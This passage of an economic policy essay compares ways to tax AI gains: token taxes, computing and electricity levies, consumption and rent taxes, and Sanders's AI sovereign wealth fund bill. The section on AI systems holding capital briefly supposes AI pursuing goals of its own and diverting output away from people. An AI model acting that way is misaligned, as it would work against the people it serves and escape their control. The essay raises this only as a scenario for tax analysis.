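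The checks are also weaker when a host owns its machines, because the company that owes the tax also keeps the records. Irwin and colleagues would give it the same duties, but the government would lose an independent source of records.

A tax on the amount billed makes some of these checks less important, because a tax office can compare a host's reported sales with its invoices and bank deposits. Token counts matter more if the government charges a fixed sum per token.

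Whether a token tax is a fixed sum per token or a percentage of the price affects one of the main arguments for taxing tokens instead of the operations a computer performs. Irwin and colleagues imagine a developer that halves the computing needed to write a 1,000-token answer. A tax on operations would fall by half even though the answer replaces as much human work as before, while a tax on tokens would stay the same. But the tax on tokens would stay the same only if it were a fixed sum per token. Competing hosts would pass the saving on to customers, so a percentage tax would fall with the price.

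A fixed sum has the opposite problem. OpenRouter's average price fell 83% during 2026, so a fixed tax set at 10% of January's price would have been about 59% of November's price.

### What the tax would raise

In the earlier example of competing hosts, demand followed P = 10 − Q and running the model cost 2 per unit. Hosts charged 2, sold eight units and made no profit, so a pledge of profits raised nothing.

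Suppose the government charges hosts 0.5 per unit. They have to raise the price to 2.5 to cover their costs, and customers buy 7.5 units. The government collects 0.5 × 7.5 = 3.75. Buyers' surplus falls from 32 to 28.125, a loss of 3.875, so society has a net loss of 0.125. This loss comes from the half unit that people no longer buy, which they valued at 2.25 per unit on average and which cost 2 per unit to supply.

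Buyers pay the token tax, as they do with Moonshot's revenue share. They get most of the gain in this example, which is a reason to charge them. But Irwin and colleagues acknowledge that a higher price could price out people who can barely afford AI now.

Self-hosting weakens the result. If half of the taxed use moves to computers that users control, the government collects 1.875 instead of 3.75. Society can also lose much more than before. Suppose self-hosting costs 2.3 per unit because a hospital can't keep its machines as busy as a host can. The hospital saves 0.2 per unit compared with the taxed price, but uses 0.3 more per unit in computers, electricity and staff than a host would have.

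| | No tax | Tax of 0.5, no switching | Tax of 0.5, half the use switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosts' price | 2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Units that hosts sell | 8 | 7.5 | 3.75 |
| Tax collected | 0 | 3.75 | 1.875 |
| Loss to society | 0 | 0.125 | 1.25 |

The last column assumes that the people who switch use as much as they did at the taxed price. They waste 0.3 on each of 3.75 units, or 1.125, which is nine times the original loss.

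A lower tax of 0.2 would avoid this. Hosts would charge 2.2, which is less than the cost of self-hosting, so nobody would have a reason to switch. The government would collect 1.56, not much less than it gets from the higher tax after half the use has moved. The extra cost of self-hosting therefore limits how high the tax can go, and that limit will fall if models that run on cheap hardware keep improving.

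Irwin and colleagues call self-hosted models a "core issue" for their proposal because no separate company counts the tokens. They recommend research into tracking advanced chips and checking how people use them, but these methods are not ready.

The problem is smaller when a company runs a model on rented computers, as CAISI did when it tested GLM-5.2. The cloud company can't see a sale of tokens, but it knows how much computing it rented out and could collect a tax on that. The hardest cases are models small enough to run on users' own machines, such as a clinic's server or a home computer.

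### Exemptions for small sellers

Irwin and colleagues would tax only AI companies with revenue above some threshold, to protect small domestic businesses. The threshold could leave much of an open-weight market untaxed. Suppose hosts sell $1 billion of tokens a year, the tax is 10% and the threshold is $50 million. Ten hosts selling $100 million each would owe $100 million in total, but forty hosts selling $25 million each would owe nothing, just as forty equal firms would owe nothing under the Windfall Clause.

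The exemption could also help create that market. A taxed host has to charge $110 for tokens that an exempt host can sell for $100, so customers would move to small hosts. A host with $49 million in revenue would avoid growing much further, since at $51 million it would owe $5.1 million.

Whether a threshold makes sense depends on the tax's aim. INET Oxford's *Token taxes as a mechanism for reducing AI-driven power concentration* announced an October 2026 talk in which Irwin would present the tax as a check on concentrated power. Exempting small hosts fits that aim, but not the aim of raising money from AI that has no single owner. To serve the second aim, the threshold could apply to compute providers instead. If forty small hosts rented machines from three large cloud companies, those companies could collect tax on all the hosts' sales.

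Irwin and colleagues also consider delaying the tax until AI companies' profits pass a threshold, so that it doesn't slow innovation or make AI expensive too early. In a market of competing hosts, profits might never reach that threshold, even if users were gaining enormously.

### Why business use might be exempt

The token tax would apply only to final consumption. A person who pays for a chatbot to plan a holiday would owe it, but a bank that buys the same service to answer its customers' questions would not.

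This would remove much of the tax base. If businesses accounted for four fifths of the 7.5 units in the example, the government would collect 0.75 instead of 3.75. It would also be hard to apply, because many services sell to both consumers and businesses. A hobbyist's subscription to Cursor would be final consumption, while a bank programmer's identical subscription would be business use.

The exemption also conflicts with Irwin and colleagues' concern about self-hosting, where companies run open models internally to avoid the tax. A shipping firm that plans its routes with AI, for example, would be using it to supply another service, so it would presumably owe nothing even if it bought tokens from a host.

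*Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) makes the economic case for the exemption. Suppose a firm can do a job with AI for $2 or with other software for $2.20. A $0.50 tax on AI would make the firm choose the other software, which wastes $0.20. If the government taxes the firm's finished product instead, the firm has no reason to choose the more expensive method.

Exempting businesses from a token tax works best where a general consumption tax already covers the finished product. The United States has no national tax of this kind, so the exemption would leave most of the gains from business use there untaxed except by existing income and sales taxes.

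The *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), introduced on August 6, went to two committees of the House of Representatives. When unemployment is 5% or less, the bill would charge AI companies 2% of the value of their tokens or 3% of their revenue from AI services and certain deals with affiliates, whichever is higher. The rates would rise with unemployment, and the money would pay for jobs in fields such as housing and child care. For open-weight models, the company that deploys the model would pay if it uses the model to reduce workforce costs, according to *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026).

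Suppose a shipping firm uses an open model on its own servers to replace 50 planners who earned $80,000 each. PolicyRisk's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* bases the token calculation on fair market value. If the bill covers the firm and a host would have charged $1 million for the same tokens, the firm would owe $20,000. It saves $4 million in wages, so the tax would hardly affect its decision to replace the planners.

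The government would also have to show why the planners lost their jobs. The firm might blame falling sales. A new competitor might use AI from the beginning and never hire planners. If the AI saves fuel instead of labour, the firm would probably owe nothing.

Still, there can be a reason to tax business use. If AI costs 2 and a worker costs 2.2, keeping the worker wastes 0.2 but preserves a job. Korinek and Lockwood cite a 2025 paper in which Korinek and Stiglitz argue that discouraging technology that replaces workers can be worthwhile when compensating them afterwards is costly. Discouraging it no longer helps once AI has made most human labour nearly worthless.

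### Taxing consumption while people are the main consumers

Korinek and Lockwood's framework has two stages. In the first, AI does more and more of the work, but people still consume most of what the economy produces. Taxes on wages then raise less. If α is the share of income that goes to owners of capital and ε measures how strongly working hours respond to after-tax pay, the most that a tax on labour can raise, as a share of output, is:

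(1 − α) ÷ (1 + ε(1 − α))

If ε is 0.5 and owners of capital receive a third of income, the maximum is 50% of output. If their share rises to 90%, the maximum falls to about 9.5%.

A tax on consumption can make up for this without discouraging saving. Suppose the rate is 25% and someone has $100, which buys goods worth $80 before tax. If they invest it for a year at 10%, they have $110, which buys goods worth $88, so they still gain 10% by waiting. If the government instead took half of investment income, they could spend $100 now or $105 next year, so they would gain only 5% by waiting. People would invest less, and the economy would have fewer machines in the future.

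The consumption tax in this example is equivalent to a 20% tax on wages plus a one-time 20% tax on existing wealth. People who got rich from AI shares would therefore pay when they spent the money. If the government divides the revenue equally among everyone, the poor receive more than they pay.

Korinek and Lockwood think a token tax on final use fits this stage. It would work like a sales tax on one kind of service. A general consumption tax would raise much more, and they estimate that a rate of about 37.5% would replace all current American tax revenue.

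People can avoid a consumption tax by doing for themselves what they would otherwise buy. Korinek and Lockwood's example is washing dishes by hand instead of using a dishwasher. Self-hosting poses a similar problem for a token tax, because users run the model themselves instead of buying the service from a host. Korinek and Lockwood suggest higher taxes on taxable goods that people use together with untaxed ones. For self-hosting, those goods would include graphics cards, which is an argument for an equipment levy like Germany's.

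### Taxing computing and the profits of chip makers

Taxes on computing can discourage investment. Suppose a data centre would cost $100 million and earn $8 million a year, and investors need at least $7 million a year to build it. A tax of $2 million a year on its computers would leave $6 million, so they wouldn't build it. The government would collect nothing, and users would have less computing power. Reason Foundation's *A 'compute tax' is the wrong answer* quotes Korinek and Lockwood's comparison of such a tax with "taxing steel during the industrial revolution".

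The case is different when a company earns rent, which is income beyond what it would need to keep doing the same work. If a chip maker would supply a chip for $10,000 but can charge $30,000 because it has few rivals, the government could take half of the extra $20,000 and the company would still want to make the chip. Korinek and Lockwood therefore consider monopoly profits from making computing equipment a good thing to tax.

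In the market example, a chip maker whose markup was half of the running cost earned 8. A 50% tax on this profit would raise 4, slightly more than the token tax. The price wouldn't change, because the price that maximizes the chip maker's total profit also maximizes the half it keeps. Self-hosting wouldn't reduce the revenue much, since people who run their own models need chips too.

Rent is hard to tell apart from an ordinary reward for investment. Korinek and Lockwood describe a cash-flow tax that could, in principle, separate them. A company immediately deducts everything it invests, but can't deduct interest on its debts. Suppose the rate is 40%, investors need a 10% return, and the company spends $100 developing a chip. Its tax bill falls by $40. If it earns $110 a year later, it pays $44, which only repays the $40 with 10% interest. If it earns $150, it pays $60. The extra $16 is 40%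 of the $40 it earned above the required return.

If the chip failed, the government would still have to let the company keep the $40, even if the company had no other profits to deduct it from. Otherwise, the government would tax successful projects without sharing the losses on failed ones. Chip makers could also argue that a very high profit on one design compensates them for the risk that it would fail.

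If half of NVIDIA's $77.5 billion in operating income for its latest quarter was rent, a 50% tax on that rent would raise about $19.4 billion. Such companies now pay less US tax than the official rates suggest. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) reports that NVIDIA received $6.8 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI pay no federal corporate income tax because they aren't profitable.

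### When AI systems hold the capital

In Korinek and Lockwood's second stage, AI systems own most of the capital and use much of what they produce for purposes that don't benefit people. This could happen if a few very rich owners let their AI companies reinvest nearly everything, or if the AI systems pursued goals of their own. A consumption tax would then raise too little, and the government would have to tax capital directly.

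They compare this with harvesting from a growing tree. A large harvest gives people more now but leaves less to grow. In their model, a single AI entity owns all the capital, K. After the AI's own spending, the remaining capital grows by a factor g each year. The government takes a share τ of the result for people to consume, which gives them τgK and leaves (1 − τ)gK for the next year.

People give next year's consumption a weight of β compared with this year's. The model also assumes that a 1% rise in consumption is worth the same to people at any level of income. Raising τ increases the share that people receive every year but slows the growth of the capital. The benefit and the cost of a small increase are equal when:

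1/τ = β ÷ ((1 − β)(1 − τ))

This simplifies to τ = 1 − β. If β is 0.96, the best rate is 4%.

Suppose the AI starts with capital worth 100 and g is 1.2. A 4% tax would take 4.8 in the first year, about a quarter of that year's growth of 20, and the capital would then grow by 15.2% a year. A 10% tax would take 12 in the first year but cut growth to 8%. After 15 years, the 4% tax would collect more each year than the 10% tax.

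The result depends on how willing people are to postpone consumption. With the same β and g but less willingness, Korinek and Lockwood find a best rate of about 11%. People who expect to be much richer later have a reason to take more now. Any rent could be taxed at a far higher rate, approaching 100%.

The model also has only one taxpayer. Korinek and Lockwood suggest that corporate income tax could be a starting point, since it already applies to nonhuman legal entities. But if thousands of AI agents held wealth that wasn't in any company's name, the government would first have to make them hold it through registered companies or find some other party to bill.

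### Deciding who counts as an AI developer

A tax on AI developers would run into problems much sooner, because lawmakers would have to define who counts as a developer. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, ask whether a firm that fine-tunes someone else's model is a developer, and whether it matters if that model has open weights. A firm can also adapt a model without training it, by giving it detailed instructions and examples. Lawmakers could exclude small developers, but they would have to choose whether to define "small" by model size, training data, compute or revenue.

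Any of these definitions would give firms a reason to change their behaviour. If the tax began at a certain amount of compute, a firm might stop just below it. If it applied to everything an AI firm did, the firm might move its non-AI business into a separate company. A tax on all training could lead firms to use models unchanged, even when fine-tuning would make them more useful. A definition can also be arbitrary, like the EU's one-third test, which leaves out small fine-tuners however many there are.

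Faivre and Cen suggest taxing things that are easier to observe, such as profits, purchases of AI services or electricity. Another option is to tax the data-centre activity of any firm that advertises what it sells as an "AI product". This would discourage exaggerated marketing, but a host could avoid the tax by dropping the term, and the tax would miss the shipping firm, which advertised only shipping.

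They also mention that lawmakers could exempt open-weight models from some taxes. Exempting them from a token tax would leave most of the tokens on OpenRouter untaxed, although a host's customers benefit from a model whether or not its developer published the weights.

### What each tax would miss when weights are open

A token tax doesn't require defining who counts as a developer, but it covers only part of what people do with AI. Faivre and Cen point out that it largely misses the training of new models and may encourage companies to run AI internally. They suggest taxing purchases of data-centre computing, which would cover both training and running models. Large companies could avoid this tax by building their own data centres. A fixed charge per unit of computing could also cover computing in those centres, though someone would have to measure it.

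Electricity is easier to measure because power companies already meter it. Thomson Reuters' *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* describes a bill that would charge data centres with more than one megawatt of capacity a tax of one cent per kilowatt-hour. The bill's sponsor expects the tax to raise $1.76 billion a year. It would apply to a video service's servers as well as an AI company's, and the amount owed would depend little on how much anyone gained.

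| What the government taxes | What the tax covers | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | Sales by any host, whoever built the model | Self-hosting, most training and any exempt business use |
| Data-centre computing | Training and running models on rented computers | Computers that users own, unless the tax includes their own use |
| Data-centre electricity | All work at large sites, including work unrelated to AI | Small sites and home computers |
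| Chips | New chips for hosts and self-hosters, including chips for other purposes | Chips that people already own |
| Chip makers' rents | Monopoly profits, whoever uses the chips | Gains that go to users and hosts |
| General consumption | Spending paid for by gains from AI or anything else | Free use at home, and gains that people never spend |

The differences are large for a company that runs its own models. Suppose the shipping firm saves $10 million a year by running an open model on ten servers, each of which costs $400,000 and draws 10 kilowatts around the clock.

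- **Token tax:** The firm owes nothing, because nobody sells it any tokens.
- **Data-centre computing tax:** It owes nothing if the tax applies only to purchases of computing, since it owns its servers.
- **Electricity tax:** The servers use 876,000 kilowatt-hours a year, so the tax would be $8,760. But the site is a tenth of the size at which the proposed tax begins, and the firm owes nothing.
- **Equipment levy:** A 5% levy on the servers raises $200,000 once, when the firm buys them.
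- **General consumption tax:** At a rate of 25%, the government collects $2 million a year if people spend the whole saving. It doesn't matter whether the firm pays the money to shareholders or lowers its prices and leaves customers with more to spend on other things.

The government could collect the $2 million without knowing that the firm used AI. For the same reason, it would collect just as much if the $10 million in savings had come from better weather.

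## The American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act: public ownership and people abroad

A consumption tax reaches the gains from AI only when people spend them, and very rich owners may not do that for decades. A government could instead own shares in AI companies. U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed this in June 2026 in the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which would make large AI companies give half their shares to a public fund. The fund wouldn't depend on promises from the companies, but it would make money only if the wealth from AI showed up in the share prices of companies that the government could identify and tax.

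### Which companies would pay, and how

The tax applies to any corporation or partnership with more than $200 million in yearly sales from AI, including the sales of affiliates under common control. Four kinds of business count:

- AI data centres
- chips, computers and other equipment for training or running AI at scale
- developing, distributing or selling a model that took at least 10²⁵ operations to train
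- advanced robotics

NVIDIA would therefore pay as well as OpenAI. The Treasury would adjust the compute threshold every year as training became more efficient.

A company would pay by issuing new shares, so it wouldn't need any cash. If it had 100 shares, it would issue another 100 to the government, which would then own half the company. A founder with ten shares would keep them but would own 5% of the company instead of 10%. If the company were worth $100 billion, the founder's stake would fall from $10 billion to $5 billion. The OpenAI Foundation's 26% stake would become 13%.

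A company with other businesses would have 90 days to separate them from its AI business, and only the AI business would owe shares. SpaceX, for example, would have to separate Cursor from its rocket business. A company that handed over too few shares would owe 60% instead of 50%.

### Who would control the shares and receive the money

A seven-member commission would manage the fund and vote its shares. The president would choose the members, with the Senate's consent, from lists drawn up by the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House. No more than four members could belong to the same party. With half the votes in each company, the commission could block decisions but would usually need other shareholders' support to pass its own proposals. It would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, and its representatives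 on company boards could pursue these goals even at the expense of profit.

Each year, Congress could spend up to 5% of the fund's average value, minus costs, on payments to the American people and on services such as health care and housing. Sen. Bernie Sanders' office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that this would start at more than $1,000 a person. The arithmetic is right, since 5% of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or about $1,030 for each of 340 million people.

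The source of the cash is less clear. The bill bars payouts that would require the fund to sell shares, so the fund would depend mainly on dividends. To pay the fund $350 billion, the companies would have to pay $700 billion to all their shareholders, more than twice NVIDIA's operating income at its latest annual rate. Many AI companies make no profit, and others reinvest most of what they earn, so the fund might have to borrow against its shares.

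Payments would also vary from year to year. Alaska's oil fund, which the bill cites as a model, paid each resident $3,284 in 2022 and $1,000 in 2025. Sanders's office argues that if AI companies lost value, the companies would bear the losses, not the government. The government would have paid nothing for its shares, but a 25% fall in their price would still cut the yearly payment to about $770.

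BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) showed the bill still in committee in August, with Sanders as its only sponsor. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) described it as unlikely to become law under a Republican Congress. It will expire when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, though Sanders could reintroduce it. Faivre and Cen note that Congress can pass tax bills through a budget procedure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate. The rule that breaks up companies might not qualify, because the procedure is limited to budget measures.

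### What the tax would reach when AI has no single owner

The bill handles two of the four questions well. Large businesses would have to report their biggest purchases of AI and name the sellers, which would help the Treasury identify companies that owed the tax. A company would owe the tax by law, even if it had never promised to share. The answers to the other two questions, whether the company holds the gains and whether the government can make it pay, vary from case to case.

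The Act would be hardest to enforce against a foreign developer of open weights, such as Moonshot. Its definition covers "any corporation or partnership" and doesn't require the company to be American. But the bill also has special rules for American companies that move abroad, which would be unnecessary if every foreign company owed the tax. Even if Moonshot did owe it, an American court couldn't easily make a Chinese company issue half its shares to the US Treasury. The United States could threaten to ban Moonshot's sales, but people could still download its weights.

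Some developers would also be too small for the Act to cover. Z.ai's 2025 revenue was about half the threshold. Even if it were covered, a half stake in Z.ai would be a claim on the company's own future profits, not on what other people earned by running its models.

In *Sharing the Algorithm*, Bearer-Friend and Polcz, the law professors who proposed this kind of tax, worry about its effect on fine-tuners. They ask whether a programmer who builds a small business on an altered open-source model should have to give up part of it. They suggest taxing only the makers of foundational models or exempting firms with low revenue. The bill's $200 million revenue threshold would protect the programmer but not Cursor, whose revenue was about ten times that amount. Cursor's own training of Composer 2 probably also passed the compute threshold, even without counting Moonshot's work.

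Cursor is also the best example of how shares can capture value that a pledge of profits would miss. If the government had owned half of Cursor when SpaceX bought it for $60 billion, the government's stake would have been worth $30 billion, assuming the same price.

A host with more than $200 million in sales would probably count as distributing or selling a model, even if its shares weren't publicly traded. The Treasury would value such shares using recent transactions or appraisals. But if competition kept the host's profits near zero, half its shares would be worth little. Hosts below the threshold would owe nothing, however many there were.

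A network without shares might still count as a partnership, because American tax law defines the term to include many unincorporated groups that do business together. The government would then be entitled to new interests in the network's capital or profits. It isn't obvious whether crypto tokens are such interests, or who would have to issue them. The Treasury could press the holders of the three keys that control Bittensor's software. Covenant-72B wouldn't meet the definition of an AI service anyway, because training it took only about a twentieth of the required compute.

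The shipping firm that runs an open model on its own servers has no AI sales, so it would owe no shares even if AI had doubled its profits.

### The case for taking shares

In *An AI Tax Could Be the Great Equalizer America Needs*, Polcz and Bearer-Friend (2026) write that Sanders's bill adopted their framework. Their main argument for shares is that income taxes arrive late, because a technology company can lose money for years while its owners become very rich. A government that owns shares gains as soon as investors expect large profits. It also gains from profits made anywhere in the world, so the parent company can't reduce the public's portion by recording its earnings in a low-tax country.

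Government ownership of shares can also discourage investment less than a yearly tax on capital does. In the earlier example, a $2 million yearly tax stopped investors from building a $100 million data centre that would have earned $8 million a year. Suppose the government already owns half the company, and the company pays for the data centre from its own cash. The private owners in effect bear $50 million of the cost and receive $4 million a year. That is an 8% return, more than the 7% they need, so they still want to build.

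Korinek and Lockwood make a similar case for public investment funds, which they list among the measures to take before AI replaces most labour. Nobody knows how profitable AI will be, and a government that owns shares doesn't have to guess the right tax rate in advance. But the funds they describe would invest in AI companies, while Sanders's fund would take shares without paying for them.

Another rule in the bill would undo much of this advantage. Whenever a company issued shares to new investors or employees, it would have to give the government an equal number. If the company sold $100 million of shares to pay for the same data centre, it would have to give the government another $100 million worth for free. The data centre would then have to be worth $200 million for the existing private owners to break even. Investors who wanted a 7% return would value its $8 million a year at only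 about $114 million, so the company wouldn't build it. Companies would have a strong reason to borrow instead, and young companies that depend on selling shares would suffer most.

Bearer-Friend and Polcz also want the public to have a say in how companies use AI, for example to reduce discrimination. But they "do not envision a controlling interest", and they leave the rate to politicians. Sanders chose a rate that would give the public slightly less than a controlling interest.

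### Expropriation, relocation and divided loyalties

Shareholders would probably argue in court that the government had taken their property without compensation, which the US Constitution forbids. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) says that companies or their shareholders may challenge the law. Bearer-Friend and Polcz reply that new shares only dilute the old ones. This distinction may matter legally, but a founder whose stake falls from $10 billion to $5 billion has lost as much as if the government had seized half their shares.

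Bearer-Friend and Polcz's better argument is that a tax doesn't have to be paid in cash. LPE Project's *What a Tax on AI Can Teach the Left* cites a 1929 case in which the Supreme Court allowed Maryland to collect a tax in oyster shells, which the Court regarded as ordinary articles of commerce. Bearer-Friend and Polcz think courts could treat publicly traded shares like cash, but acknowledge that no court has tested this. Rarely traded shares in a private company are harder to compare with either cash or oyster shells. There is a recent precedent for paying in shares, but it was a settlement rather than a tax. Clearview AI, a facial-recognition company, agreed to give the people it had harmed a 23% stake.

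Investors would also worry about a second tax. Windfall Trust's *Brief #12* warns that they might leave in case a government that has taken shares once does it again. If they saw a one-in-five chance that a later Congress would take another half, they would value their shares 10% lower. Buying shares at the market price would avoid this fear, but the government would have to find the money.

Critics quoted by The Center Square predict that the bill would push AI companies offshore. To prevent this, the bill treats some foreign companies as American after they take over an American AI company. One test is whether the American company's old shareholders own more than half of the foreign company. Another is whether the foreign company's managers stay mainly in the United States and at least a quarter of its staff, pay, assets or income remains there. These rules wouldn't stop founders from starting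 a company abroad. The threshold would give them a strong reason to do so, since the owners of a start-up worth $5 billion would lose $2.5 billion if its AI sales grew from $199 million to $201 million.

The government would also have to regulate companies it half owned. In Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*, Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, points out that the government buys from, taxes and investigates these companies, and can prosecute them. As a part owner, it would lose money whenever it did any of this too strictly.

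That conflict could be especially bad for open models. If free models halved the value of the leading companies, the fund would lose $3.5 trillion, even if users gained more than that. Officials who wanted to protect the yearly payment would have a reason to restrict open weights. The commission must promote fair competition, but voters expecting their $1,000 would put pressure on Congress and the president, who would set the rules for AI.

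Windfall Trust also warns that a fund holding shares in the leading developers would miss gains that went to suppliers, users or consumers. Sanders has since published the bill, which covers suppliers such as chip makers and data centres. But the fund would still miss a shipping firm's higher profits and a patient's savings from a cheaper diagnosis. A fund that held shares in every large company would capture the shipping firm's profits but not the patient's savings.

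### Voluntary public stakes

OpenAI has proposed a similar fund without the compulsory tax. The bill quotes OpenAI's 2026 call for a "Public Wealth Fund" that would give every citizen a stake in economic growth driven by AI. Sanders presents this as support for his idea, but a company can favour a public fund without agreeing to give up half its shares. Like the bill, OpenAI's proposal is meant for the citizens of one country.

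President Trump has discussed voluntary stakes with AI companies. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has suggested that other companies follow his lead. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) calculates that 2% of a company worth $3 trillion would be $60 billion. Paying out 5% of that each year would give each American about $9 a year. Voluntary stakes are also weak in the same way as pledges, because a company that expects to do very well can decline.

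### A benefit for humanity, paid to one country

The Windfall Clause was meant to benefit humanity, and Sanders gives a similar reason for his tax. According to the bill's findings, AI draws its value from "humanity's collective intelligence" and the wealth it creates must benefit humanity. But the payments would go to people in the United States, about 4% of the world's population.

If AI companies owe the public because they trained their models on humanity's books, songs and conversations, a Kenyan novelist has as good a claim as an American one. Americans have other claims because many of the companies depend on American courts, universities and infrastructure, and American workers may lose jobs to AI sooner than workers in poorer countries. A government also answers to its own voters. These are reasons to give Americans more than an equal share, but they don't justify giving everyone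 else nothing.

The same $350 billion divided equally among the world's 8.2 billion people would come to about $43 each. That is about two weeks' income for someone living on $3 a day, but few American voters would accept it in place of $1,030.

Other countries could try to tax American AI companies themselves. They have already tried this with search engines, social networks and online shops.

### What happened when countries taxed foreign technology firms

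A digital services tax charges a large technology company a percentage of its revenue from users in a country, even if the company has no office there. Governments adopted these taxes because ordinary corporate tax depends heavily on where a company records its profit. Irwin and colleagues explain that technology companies can transfer ownership of software and other intangible assets to affiliates in low-tax countries, so the countries where their users live collect little.

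Most of the companies large enough to owe these taxes are American, and the US government regards the taxes as discrimination. After France introduced a 3% tax in 2019, the United States announced tariffs of 25% on $1.3 billion of French goods but suspended them before they took effect. In February 2025, President Trump ordered officials to consider new tariffs against countries with such taxes.

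Canada's 3% tax would have raised about C$7.2 billion over five years, according to the country's parliamentary budget office, and the first payments were due on June 30, 2025. On June 27, Trump broke off trade talks because of the tax. Two days later, Canada announced that it would repeal the tax, and the talks resumed. Britain, by contrast, kept its 2% tax when it made a trade deal with the United States in May 2025.

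Bearer-Friend and Polcz note obstacles other than retaliation: digital services taxes can raise prices for consumers, and the European Union has had limited influence because its members mostly control their own taxes.

In 2021, more than 130 countries backed a two-part plan that was supposed to make these taxes unnecessary. The first part would have let countries tax some of the profits that the largest companies earned from local customers, but it has never come into force. The second part set a minimum tax of 15% on large multinational companies. If a company paid less than that in one country, other countries could collect the difference.

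The United States objected to this as well, and Congress considered a retaliatory tax on investors from countries that applied it to American companies. In January 2026, the countries in the agreement accepted a compromise called the side-by-side arrangement. It exempts groups with American parent companies from most of the top-up taxes that other countries could have charged. A country can still apply a 15% minimum tax to profits recorded within its borders, but that does little for a country whose residents buy AI over the internet from a company that records no profit there.

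Poorer countries have had more influence at the United Nations, where each country has one vote. In December 2024, the General Assembly approved terms for negotiating a tax convention and a separate protocol on services sold across borders. The United States left the talks in February 2025. The remaining countries are due to finish the texts in 2027. The convention wouldn't bind the United States unless the country joined, but it could help other countries agree on how to tax payments that their residents send abroad.

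Irwin and colleagues list a possible veto by the leading AI countries as one objection to a token tax. Canada's experience suggests this is a serious risk even for a rich country. A small country might expect to raise $50 million a year by taxing AI use, but it could lose more than that if the United States put a 10% tariff on $2 billion of its exports. The tax would be harder to portray as discrimination if it also applied to domestic sellers and had no threshold that singled out large American companies.

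### Taxing use or transferring money

Taxes on chips, data centres and company shares favour the countries that have them. A token tax would also raise money for countries without AI companies, but a country that uses little AI would raise little from it, even if the United States never objected.

Suppose a rich country has 300 million people who each spend $2,000 a year on AI, and a group of poor countries has 700 million people who each spend $10. Every country charges a 10% tax on AI use.

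| | Rich country | Poor countries |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on AI, per person | $2,000 | $10 |
| Tax collected, per person | $200 | $1 |
| Left after the rich country transfers 5% of its tax revenue, per person | $190 | $5.29 |

The rich country collects $60 billion and the poor countries collect $700 million. Transferring 5% of the rich country's revenue would give the poor countries $3 billion, more than four times what they collect themselves.

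The tax on use compares even less favourably because the poor countries' own residents may pay it. When competing hosts sell an open model, they add the whole tax to the price, so the tax moves $1 from a user in a poor country to that user's government and brings in no money from abroad. A closed seller with no rivals would absorb part of the tax. In the earlier market example, such a seller charged 6. With a tax of 0.5 per unit, it would charge 6.25, so buyers and the foreign company would each bear half. Taxing use therefore brings in less foreign money as open models become more competitive, although users in the poor countries benefit from the lower prices.

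A tax on use would still give poor countries money they control, without depending on anyone's generosity, and their revenue would grow if they used more AI. If AI spending reached $200 per person, the same tax would raise $20 per person. But the countries that most need help may take the longest to reach that level.

Transfers can reach those countries sooner, but they depend on a promise by the rich country. The record of foreign aid is discouraging. In 1970, the UN General Assembly set a target for rich countries to give 0.7% of national income. In 2024, the main donor countries gave 0.33% on average, and only four reached it. These donors are easy to identify and have plenty of money, but poor countries can't make them pay.

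Congress could amend Sanders's bill to send some of the money abroad. If a tenth of the yearly payout went abroad, the payment to each American would fall from about $1,030 to $926. That tenth, $35 billion, would provide $50 a year for each of the roughly 700 million people in extreme poverty. But a later Congress could repeal the provision, and the people who lost the money would have no vote in American elections.
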